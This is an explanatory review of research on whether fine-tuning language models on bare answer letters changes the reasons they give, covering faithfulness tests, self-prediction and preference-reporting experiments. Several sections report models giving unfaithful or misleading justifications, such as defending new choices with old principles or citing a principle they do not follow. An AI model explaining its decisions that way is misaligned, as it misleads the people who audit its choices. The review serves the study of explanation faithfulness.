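# Whether fine-tuning language models on bare choices changes the justifications they give

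## Bare-choice training and what counts as a changed justification

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine how input becomes output. Fine-tuning changes those weights by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a response for the model to learn. The response can be as long as an essay or as short as one letter.

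When each response in the training data is a single letter, the data contain decisions but no reasons for them. The trained model will still give reasons if a user asks. People use these reasons to check how a system decides, so it matters whether training that changes the decisions also changes the reasons to match. Researchers have been testing this since 2023.

### What the training rewards

Suppose a prompt offers (A) a certain £50 or (B) a coin toss for £120, and the training example gives "B" as the answer and stops there. Supervised fine-tuning of this kind, in which the target is only the selected answer, is bare-choice training. Write x for the prompt, y for the letter and p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to that letter. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

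L = −log p(y|x)

averaged over all the examples. A model that gives B a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on this prompt (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 the loss is 0.11.

Training on a bare choice is the shortest case of the ordinary fine-tuning loss. For a longer response, standard fine-tuning adds up −log p over every token, each conditional on the tokens before it (*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, 2026). Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that the sum can start at the first token of the answer, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) fine-tuned three open models to label hotel and product reviews "truthful" or "deceptive", with no explanation in the targets.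 Pretrained models do little better than guessing at this task; after training, the F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) were 94% and 93% on the two sets of reviews.

The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score equals that token's current probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. So each training step on the example above raises the score of B and lowers every other score, by amounts that shrink as p(B|x) approaches 1. The targets never include a justification such as "because the expected payoff is higher." But training on B changes weights that the model also uses to write its other text, including its reasons for choosing B. Those reasons may therefore shift too, though the formula doesn't determine whether they do or in which direction.

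Outcome-only reinforcement learning also leaves reasons ungraded, but it does train them. The model writes reasoning and an answer, and only the answer determines the task reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, the loss on each sampled response is the same sum of −log p, multiplied by a single reward for the whole response, as Patel explains. That sum includes the reasoning tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a refinement of this idea. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was inside the required tags, but not on what the reasoning said. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and applied the result to the entire response.

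If 4 of the 16 responses receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0, every token in a rewarded response gets a weight of about +1.7, and every token in the rest gets about −0.6 (ignoring a cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model). Reasoning that happened to come before correct answers therefore becomes more likely, whether or not it is sound. So a new style of reasoning after outcome-only reinforcement learning may be a direct product of the training, whereas new reasons after bare-choice training can only be a side effect. Applying findings from one kind of training to the other requires an argument.

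### Reasons before, reasons after, and self-descriptions

A justification is the reason a model gives for a particular choice, either before or after making it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish the two. In chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning from the question, then answers using both. In a post-hoc explanation, it answers from the question alone, then explains using the question and the answer. They expected chain of thought to reveal more about how the model decides, but it made no substantial difference with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People who read an explanation and inferred the model's answers to related yes-or-no questions were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one inconsistent case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then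 said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

After bare-choice training, the order in which the user asks for the choice and the reasons can also affect the choice itself. The model has learned to give its answer letter immediately, and it does the same when the user asks for reasons afterwards. If the user asks for reasons first, the letter follows a passage of text that no training example contained, and it may differ.

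A self-description such as "I prefer risk" differs from a justification because it describes the model's general tendencies rather than a particular gamble. A model could describe itself correctly but never mention risk in its justifications, or mention risk in its justifications but describe itself incorrectly. Evidence about self-descriptions therefore cannot establish whether justifications change.

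### Updated, substitute and old-value justifications

A hypothetical lending case illustrates the possible outcomes. A model compares pairs of loan applicants. Before fine-tuning, it picks whoever has more income left after debts and gives that as its reason. Developers then fine-tune it on several thousand pairs. The target for each pair is a single letter, which always identifies the applicant who has lived longer at their current address. If the training works, time at address becomes the deciding factor, meaning the input feature that, when changed, changes the model's choice. The model is then given applicant A, who has healthier finances and has lived at one address for two years, and applicant B, who has lived at one for eleven. It picks B, and the user asks why.

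The model might answer that B has been at the same address for eleven years. This is an updated justification, because it names the deciding factor that the training installed. A substitute justification would be that B is asking for a smaller loan, which could be true and does favour B but leaves out the address. An old-value justification would be that ability to repay comes first and B is the safer applicant on that score. In that case, the model defends its choice with a principle it held before the training, even though that principle would have ruled the choice out.

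The old-value answer and the substitute both leave out the address, so researchers can tell them apart only with a record of what the model said before training. Real answers will often be mixed, for example by citing B's address and B's smaller loan in one sentence, and researchers have to decide beforehand how to count them. Researchers have observed both kinds of answer that omit the deciding factor. A loan experiment in spring 2025 found stated reasons that left it out. Since October 2025, studies of motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it is already inclined to reach, have found models using old principles to defend new choices.

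### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what influenced the model's choice, which is different from being convincing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who in 2020 separated an explanation's plausibility to human readers from its accuracy about the model's process. They also held that faithfulness comes in degrees. In the example, the smaller loan is a plausible explanation for preferring B, but an unfaithful one.

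Nobody can read a model's true reason off its weights, so researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate this with two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. If the model diagnoses disease in one and not the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues devised an automatic version that inserts random adjectives before nouns in the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't contain the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the trial gives no information about the explanation, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

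This pass-or-fail version has weaknesses. A model could pass by repeating the entire input in its explanation. It also ignores a word that moves the probability of an answer from 55% to 95%, because the answer itself does not change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a graded form that deals with both problems: it measures how far the whole set of answer probabilities moves, and checks whether explanations mention the altered feature more often when the movement is large. Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions produce inputs unlike any real case, and they test something broader. They ask other models to predict how the model under study will answer a similar, real case, once with its explanation and once without, and compute

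(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanation delivers. A score of 1 means the explanation makes predictions perfect, and a negative score means it makes them worse.

Whether a justification counts as faithful can depend on the test used. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports strong disagreement among existing faithfulness tests, so scores from different tests should not be compared. Studies of bare-choice training have an advantage because the researchers chose the factor meant to drive the model's choices and know what to look for. They still have to vary that factor and check that the choices change, since a model can match the answer letters it was trained on by using another feature that happened to correlate with the intended one.

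### The need for a baseline

Unfaithful reasons are common in models that have had no bare-choice training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) summarizes several years of studies in which models left influential features out of their explanations and changed their answers in response to hints in the prompt without acknowledging the hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes gave the same answer to two opposite questions and switched arguments to defend it both times.

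Newer models' explanations are more useful for predicting their behaviour, though some are still badly misleading. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) found in *ALMANACS* that explanations from two small models gave, on average, no help in predicting those models' behaviour. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 7,000 pairs of cases and found that every model's explanations helped, delivering between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in prediction. But roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. For example, in a dilemma where driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, GPT-5.2 drove on and said it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures", but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

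A mismatch between a model's choice and its stated reason after fine-tuning is, by itself, weak evidence that the training caused it. Zhao and Daumé scored how much more each explanation supported the answer it defended than the opposite answer, and by this measure they rated between 62% and 86% of their models' explanations inconsistent. Those models had already gone through bare-choice training on the review labels, but there is no comparable figure for the models without that training.

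In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested models' explanations both before and after training. They asked two sizes of Tulu-2 to explain their classifications of short texts in three ways, for instance by naming the most important word. They then edited the text according to each explanation, which passed if the answer flipped. Before training, between 5% and 32% of explanations passed, depending on the task and the kind of explanation. After training on correct labels alone, the pass rate fell in 12 of 18 comparisons, including all six on a news-topic task, where it roughly halved.

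Training on bare, correct labels may have damaged the model's explanations, or it may have made the model surer of its answers, so that changing one word flips them less often whatever the explanation says. The highest achievable score on this test is also low. On a sentiment task, changing even the word that a systematic search had found most influential flipped the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time. Training on correct labels also need not give the model a new factor to base its answers on. For a study that does add one, the result suggests comparing the trained model with both its untrained original and a copy trained on letters that carry no new rule.

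### How much follows from the new answer alone

A model may also give new reasons merely because it is explaining a new answer. When Zhao and Daumé had GPT-4 explain why a hotel review was truthful and also why it was deceptive, it cited the same positive language both times. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". No choice existed at that point, because the preceding text was the same in every run, and the models' later reports spread over all ten options. Once sampling had picked an option and it appeared in the conversation, the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of cases, and their explanations followed it too. Chance determined the pick, so those explanations cannot have reported its cause. The work is a single-author preprint on an arbitrary task,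 but the mechanism should hold wherever a model explains an answer it can see.

People can also give reasons for a choice they did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses, then secretly swapped in the rejected one when asking for their reasons. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

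For justifications given after the answer, the two sources of change separate exactly. Let r be a type of reason, P_0 the probabilities of the untrained model and P_ft those of the fine-tuned one. The chance of seeing r is the chance of each answer times the chance of r given that answer, added up over the answers. Take this sum before and after training, subtract, and rearrange:

P_ft(r|x) − P_0(r|x) = Σ_y [P_ft(y|x) − P_0(y|x)] P_0(r|x,y) + Σ_y P_ft(y|x) [P_ft(r|x,y) − P_0(r|x,y)]

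The first sum is the part due to changed choices. It keeps the old way of justifying each answer and changes only how often the model gives each answer. The second sum is the part due to a changed way of justifying answers, with the new choices held fixed.

Here is an invented example, in which training on bare letters turns a cautious model into a risk-taker and r is "cites the upside".

| | Before training | After training |
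|---|---|---|
| Chooses the risky option | 10% | 90% |
| Cites the upside after a risky choice | 80% | 90% |
| Cites the upside after a safe choice | 5% | 25% |
| Cites the upside overall | 12.5% | 83.5% |

The 71-point rise in the bottom row overstates how much the model revised its reasons. Changed choices account for 60 points (0.8 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.60), and the changed way of justifying them accounts for 11 (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11). Before training, the model seldom took a risk, but when it did, it already cited the upside four times in five.

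The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Weighting the change in how the model justifies its choices by the old choices, and the change in choices by the new justifications, gives 52 and 19 points from the same figures. A careful study would report which version it used. Neither part measures faithfulness. If upside is now the deciding factor, a justification that cites it is accurate even where the model would have written the same words before fine-tuning.

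To estimate the split, researchers need P_0(r|x,y) for answers that the model rarely gives before fine-tuning. As a control, they can give that original model the fine-tuned model's answer and ask it why. Zhao and Daumé's prompts have a suitable format, with the question followed by an inserted answer and then a request for the main reasons. As Shkolnikov points out, the text so far determines a model's internal state, so an answer letter typed by the experimenter leaves the model in the same state as the same letter sampled by the model, provided that it appears in the same place.

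The control needs careful wording, though, because models may reject a choice attributed to them instead of justifying it. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses and then told them they had preferred the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials. When the earlier turn held only a letter and no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models, from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, but six models still caught nearly every swap. In Wu's test, the models' original choices contradicted what they were told. Inserting the letter properly avoids that contradiction, but some models may still reject an answer they would hardly ever give. A study should count these refusals. Models accepted the swap more often when their preference had been weak, so dropping the refusals would leave mostly cases with weak preferences.

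When a model reasons before it answers, there is no earlier answer letter to insert, so researchers can instead sample the untrained model many times and sort its responses by the answer they reach. In the example above, only one response in ten would end in the risky choice.

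## 2023–2024: stating a rule learned only from examples

Before testing whether models could justify newly trained choices, researchers ran a simpler test in which they gave models examples that followed an unstated rule, then asked for the rule. Three papers from 2024 established this approach. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, co-wrote all three, so they share methods and are not fully independent evidence.

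### Functions learned from their outputs

A language model does out-of-context reasoning when it states or uses something that its training examples imply, without having those examples in the prompt. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on descriptions of a chatbot, such as "Pangolin AI responds in German", then behaved like that chatbot. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse, whether models trained on examples could state what those examples imply. Each training document depends on a hidden fact, but none states it. The test questions differ in form from the training documents, and a model can answer them reliably only if it has worked out the hidden fact.

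In one task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of 19 simple functions with hidden definitions and meaningless six-letter names. Each training prompt was a few lines of Python that applied a function to a whole number between −99 and 98, and the target was only the result. For a function that divides by four and rounds down, a prompt containing −75 would have the target −19. They used 96,000 examples and repeated the fine-tuning ten times with new names. About half the examples combined functions, for instance by adding two together, but none asked for a definition.

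They then asked the model what each named function computes and ran the code it wrote to check the answer. They also measured how often the model gave the same definition when asked about the other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but it struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Its accuracy also varied widely between functions that look equally easy. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The cause is unclear, and some of the difference may be noise. The model could define x + 883 in a separate run, so large constants were not the problem.

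A harder version shows that a model can follow a rule well and still describe it badly. Each model learned a mixture of two unnamed functions from a set of five. GPT-3.5 reproduced the training pattern almost perfectly but did poorly at picking the two functions from a list, though it beat the baseline. GPT-4 identified the functions more accurately, even though it was no better at the training task.

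The coin task comes closest to bare-choice training, because many of its targets are just "H" or "T". Some models were trained on flips of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, and others on flips of a 70% coin. When asked which of the two figures was right, every model favoured 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on. The models also gave a probability of more than 90% to an outcome whose true probability was 80%. A report of "80%" would therefore be right about the training data but wrong about the model's own behaviour. The same ambiguity arises in studies of justifications whenever a model learns something slightly different from what its trainers intended.

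Existing knowledge can also distort the answer. In another task, GPT-3.5 learned the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and it named the hidden city 56% of the time on average. Treutlein and colleagues chose all five hidden cities because they were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on bare choices could give a familiar reason in place of the real one if the familiar reason fits the choices well enough.

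Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the training examples worked better than putting up to 200 of them in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out the hidden fact during training, rather than reconstructing it from remembered examples when asked. Researchers have since extended the method to preferences. Work from July 2025 onwards has traced some out-of-context reasoning to a steering vector that fine-tuning adds.

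### Rules for sorting text

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports much worse results for fine-tuned models, from work mostly completed by June 2023 on older models. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule for labelling a short string of words "True" or "False", such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To check that a model follows a rule, the researchers also test it on altered inputs, such as ones with misspellings, synonyms or extra spaces. Even a perfect score would not prove that the model follows the rule, because it could be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice unless they tried the made-up word.

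In the tests without fine-tuning, Sherburn and colleagues put 64 labelled examples in the prompt and scored each model on the three kinds of rule it applied best. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in its own words 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3 and 1% or less for three smaller models. GPT-3 applied its three kinds of rule almost as well as GPT-4 did, so trouble applying the rules cannot explain most of the gap between the two.

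For the fine-tuning tests, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 300 labelling problems and kept the ten kinds of rule on which it then made no errors. They trained it on 500 more problems with altered inputs, after which it scored above 90% on all ten, on both ordinary and altered inputs. But it did not state a single rule correctly in 200 attempts. When choosing between two written rules, it was right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For rules of the form "does not start with" a given word, it picked the correct description only 8% of the time, so it strongly preferred the wrong one.

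Training on correct explanations helped only a little. Sherburn and colleagues trained the model to explain nine of ten kinds of rule, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. The model still scored zero on seven of the ten, and its best score was 40%.

| Model | Labels ordinary inputs correctly | Labels altered inputs correctly | States the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples in prompt (best three rules) | 100% | 93% | 72% |
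| GPT-3, examples in prompt (best three rules) | 99% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on labels (ten rules) | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on explanations | not reported | not reported | 6% |

Many of the wrong answers were partly right. For example, when the rule was that the input ends with "sharp", the model trained on explanations wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. This answer included the right word but not its position. A study of justifications might give it partial credit, but ArticulateRules counts it as a failure.

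The zeros are weaker evidence about bare-choice training than they look. The fine-tuned models also had 32 labelled examples in every prompt, and the key word changed from one problem to the next, so training had made GPT-3 better at picking up a rule from the examples rather than giving it one fixed rule to remember. Sherburn and colleagues give no score for GPT-3 on the same ten rules before fine-tuning, so training may have damaged its ability to state them, or GPT-3 may never have had that ability. The model also may not have used the intended rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration (asterisks around a word) out of training, the model scored above 90% on that alteration for only three of the ten rules.

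Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may only have added a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the model's final activations that produces a label. The part of the model that writes explanations would then have no access to the rule. They did not test this. It can't hold for fine-tuning in general, because the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots* could define functions it had seen only through their outputs. That model was newer than theirs, had far more training examples and had a name to attach to each function, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites ArticulateRules as evidence that models can sometimes state rules they have learned. GPT-4's 72% supports this, but only for rules it picked up from the prompt.

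### Predicting one's own answers

In October 2024, Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour in *Looking Inward*. Typically, they showed a model a prompt, such as a sequence of animals to continue, and asked what the second letter of its answer would be. For other prompts, they asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would be the wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately and compared the model's prediction with its actual answer.

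Before this training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After about 30,000 training examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 33% to 49%. To test whether a model was drawing on anything beyond those examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

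In the experiment most relevant to bare-choice training, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour and tested whether its predictions about itself changed to match. They took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. These examples contained no questions about what the model would do. The aim was to shift GPT-4o's answers, not to make it copy Claude, and its answers to prompts outside the new training data shifted too. In the paper's illustration, the model is trained on Claude's answer to one list of countries ("Korea"), and its answer to a different list changes from "Somalia" to "China".

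The researchers then asked the retrained model to predict its answers to new prompts on which its behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only been recalling the earlier self-prediction training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. The result was similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5. So training a model on answers alone can also change what it says about itself.

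The update was far from complete, as at least 43% of the predictions matched neither the old behaviour nor the new. The model had also had extensive practice predicting its own behaviour, which an ordinary model lacks before bare-choice training. Binder and colleagues describe this experiment as indirect evidence of introspection, which they define as a model's access to facts about itself that its training data do not imply.

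### Why a correct prediction is not a reason

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may predict their own behaviour by self-simulation. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers might produce "Fuji", as they would if it were given that phrase directly, and its later layers might then pick out the "u". If so, a change in behaviour would automatically change the model's self-predictions, because the same weights produce both.

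Two other findings fit this explanation, though neither proves it. The models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, and a long answer is hard for a model to compute internally before writing the first word. The models also learned about their own probabilities, although the training examples gave only each model's most likely answer. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bat" 10% and "bear" 30%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with 70% confidence. On animal names, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points for a model trained to predict itself, but only to 21.3 for one trained to predict another model.

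Self-simulation produces the answer, but a justification needs to identify what led to it. The hypothetical lending model, for example, picks whoever has lived longer at their current address. Asked whether it would choose the applicant requesting the smaller loan, it could internally select applicant B, compare the loan sizes and correctly answer yes, without representing that time at the address determined its choice. To find the deciding factor by simulation, it would have to recompute its choice with the time at the address changed, then with the loan size changed, and so on. *Looking Inward* does not test whether models can do this. Binder and colleagues note in the paper that a model might be able to predict what it would do in a particular case but not describe its general objectives.

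Tests that come closer to asking for reasons gave worse results. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which is a question about what influences it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would use in a given situation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model did only marginally better than chance.

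Later work has also questioned whether better self-prediction shows introspection. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that one model may predict another badly just because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, without fine-tuning. A model's answers to questions about language tracked its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that some of the models that failed were fairly small. Song and colleagues' objection applies only partly to the retraining experiment, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o differ by only 1,000 training examples, but self-simulation would explain that experiment's result just as well.

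*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed". For someone checking a lending system, privileged access matters less than whether the stated reason is correct. A model might correctly name the factor that decided its choice by introspecting, recalling something it had learned about itself, or inferring it from its past choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that self-simulation gives a model information that its prompt does not contain. A model with that information could still be wrong about why it chose B.

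### Preferences and values

The models mostly had no existing position on the rules in *Connecting the Dots* and ArticulateRules. GPT-3.5, for example, had no earlier account of a function with a random six-letter name to fall back on. A model usually does have an earlier account of its preferences and values. It may already describe itself as cautious, or say that ability to repay matters most in a loan decision, and it could fall back on those statements after being trained on new choices. *Looking Inward* did include choices about wealth and short-term gain, but it asked only which option the model would pick, not why. Nobody had yet trained a model on choices alone to prefer something new and then asked it what it preferred.

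## Early 2025: reporting preferences learned from choices

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, including Owain Evans, fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious behaviour and then asked them about their tendencies. The models described these tendencies with significant accuracy, although neither the prompts nor the training data stated them.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations for this result. The models may have some access to their new tendency, or the training that made them take risks may separately have made them call themselves risk-takers. The second is easy to believe for a trait as familiar as risk-taking, because a model trained to gamble may write more like the gamblers in its pretraining data, who call themselves bold.

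Plunkett and colleagues, none of whom wrote the earlier papers, therefore tested preferences that no familiar trait could sum up. They also asked the models for much more detail than "I prefer risk".

### A hundred characters with random tastes

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose between two options on behalf of 100 characters. Each character had one kind of choice, such as condos for Macbeth and central vacuum systems for Jason Bourne. A character's options always differed on the same five attributes, which for the vacuums included suction power and noise level. The researchers prompted the models to reply with only "A" or "B", so they learned from bare choices.

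Each character's choices followed five weights, one per attribute, which the researchers drew at random between −100 and +100. A positive weight meant the character wanted more of the attribute, and a negative weight meant it wanted less. To score an option, the researchers rescaled its attributes, multiplied each by its weight and added up the results. The option with the higher score was the correct answer. The weights never appeared in the training data.

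Here is an invented example for Macbeth, with each attribute rescaled so that 0 is the bottom of its range and 1 is the top.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square footage | 80 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | −50 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walkability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | −10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 67 | −16 |

Condo A scores 72 − 10 + 10 + 0 − 5 = 67, and condo B scores 24 − 45 + 10 + 0 − 5 = −16. The training example would show the model the two condos and the answer "A". Each model trained on 5,000 such choices, 50 for each character, and went through the full set three times.

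The weights are random, so common sense doesn't help predict them. For example, this Macbeth likes low ceilings, and another character might hate natural light.

### Working out which weights a model uses

A model may not learn exactly the weights its trainers intended, so Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights it really used. They gave each trained model 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. For each attribute i, let d_i be option A's value minus option B's, divided by the width of the attribute's range. The regression assumes that

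log [P(A) / P(B)] = b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3 + b_4 d_4 + b_5 d_5

and finds the values of b that best fit the model's choices, with a mild pull towards zero. The values b_1 to b_5 are the estimated weights. Only their relative sizes matter, since doubling every weight would leave every choice the same.

In the condo example, d is 0.6 for square footage, −0.7 for ceiling height and 0 for the rest. One choice like this reveals very little. If Macbeth's weight on square footage were −10 instead of 80, so that he slightly disliked space, he would still choose condo A, by 29 points, because of its low ceilings. Telling the two Macbeths apart takes many choices with different combinations of attributes. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) treat this under-determination as a general problem for learning preferences from choices in *From Weights to Words*. It also makes justifications hard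 to judge, because "He wanted the space" sounds right even for the Macbeth who dislikes space.

The estimated weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) Both models had therefore learned most of the preferences that the choices implied.

### What the models reported

The researchers showed the models another pair of options for a character and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute in deciding, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models had to reply with five numbers and not reveal the decision. Each report came from a new conversation, so a model could not infer its weights from its earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports per character.

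The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was .54 for GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 for GPT-4o-mini (.42 to .59). So training on letters alone had changed how the models described their decisions, as well as what they chose.

If the training had only partly overwritten a model's ordinary preferences, the model could have scored well by describing what most people want. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models for their weights and compared the answers with the weights the trained models used. The correlations were .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for the other model. The interval for GPT-4o just excludes zero, so a trace of ordinary preference may have survived, but far too little to explain the .54 correlation.

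Self-simulation, which could account for the results in *Looking Inward*, is also less help here, because one simulated choice does not reveal five weights.

Still, a correlation of .54 means the reports are far from accurate. A linear prediction from the reported weights would explain only about 29% of the variance in the weights estimated from the model's choices. If both sets of weights were normally distributed around zero, the reports would get the direction of a preference right roughly 68% of the time. The model would often report, for example, that Macbeth likes high ceilings while choosing low ones for him. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because 50 choices give only an estimate of the weights in use, so the reports could be somewhat more accurate than the correlation suggests.

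### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models a second time, on correct reports. They used one example for each of 50 characters, with the intended weights as the target, and tested the models on the other 50 characters. They swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and intended weights | .84 | .87 |
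| Untrained model's reports and trained model's weights in use | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after further training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reports and weights in use for preferences never fine-tuned, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| The same, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

After a second round of training on fifty examples of how to report weights, the correlation between the models' reported and actual weights rose to .74 and .75. Those examples covered other characters, so the models had learned the test characters' weights only from choices, and had learned much more from them than they first reported. A model that explains itself poorly after training on bare choices may therefore still have the information it needs to do better. Plunkett and colleagues put the best correlation yet observed in people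 at about .80.

The last two rows concern 100 characters who never appeared in the training on choices, so the models chose for them using whatever preferences they already had. Training on reports also improved the models' accounts of these preferences, so the models had learned something more general than how to repeat weights that fine-tuning had installed. Before the training on reports, the models reported their existing preferences no better than the new random ones, even though common sense could help only with the existing ones.

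Some of the improvement may come from the model learning how to use the answer scale. The prompt asks "how heavily" the model weighted each attribute, but doesn't explain that a negative number means wanting less of it. A model that strongly prefers quiet vacuum cleaners might give noise a weight of 80, to indicate that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80. Fifty examples would correct that mistake, and accuracy would rise on every kind of character even if the model had no better access to its own preferences. Plunkett and colleagues do not report how many of the early errors were sign errors like this.

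*Introspection Adapters* later extended this idea beyond numerical preferences. It describes a single LoRA adapter, trained across many fine-tuned versions of a model, that makes other versions state the behaviours they have learned, including versions trained in very different ways.

### Why reported weights are not yet reasons

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critical review of this research, calls the study "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". But the study's controls concern the accuracy of the models' reports, which give weights rather than justifications.

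Suppose Macbeth has the same weights as before, and condo A is slightly smaller than condo B (by 0.1 of the range) but has much lower ceilings (by 0.9). Condo A loses 8 points for its size and gains 45 for its ceilings, so it wins by 37. If the ceilings were equal, condo B would win, so ceiling height is the deciding factor even though square footage has the larger weight. A model could report all five weights perfectly and still give the false explanation that it chose condo A for the space. To justify the choice correctly, it would have to combine the weights with the differences between these two condos.

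The report format also prevents omission, because the model must give a number for each of five named attributes. A model asked "Why did you choose A?" could mention only some of them. Plunkett and colleagues note that most studies of chain of thought test whether models mention, unprompted, the factors that influenced them, while theirs tests whether models can report those factors at all. Their result means a model could give an updated justification, but does not show how often it would do so unprompted.

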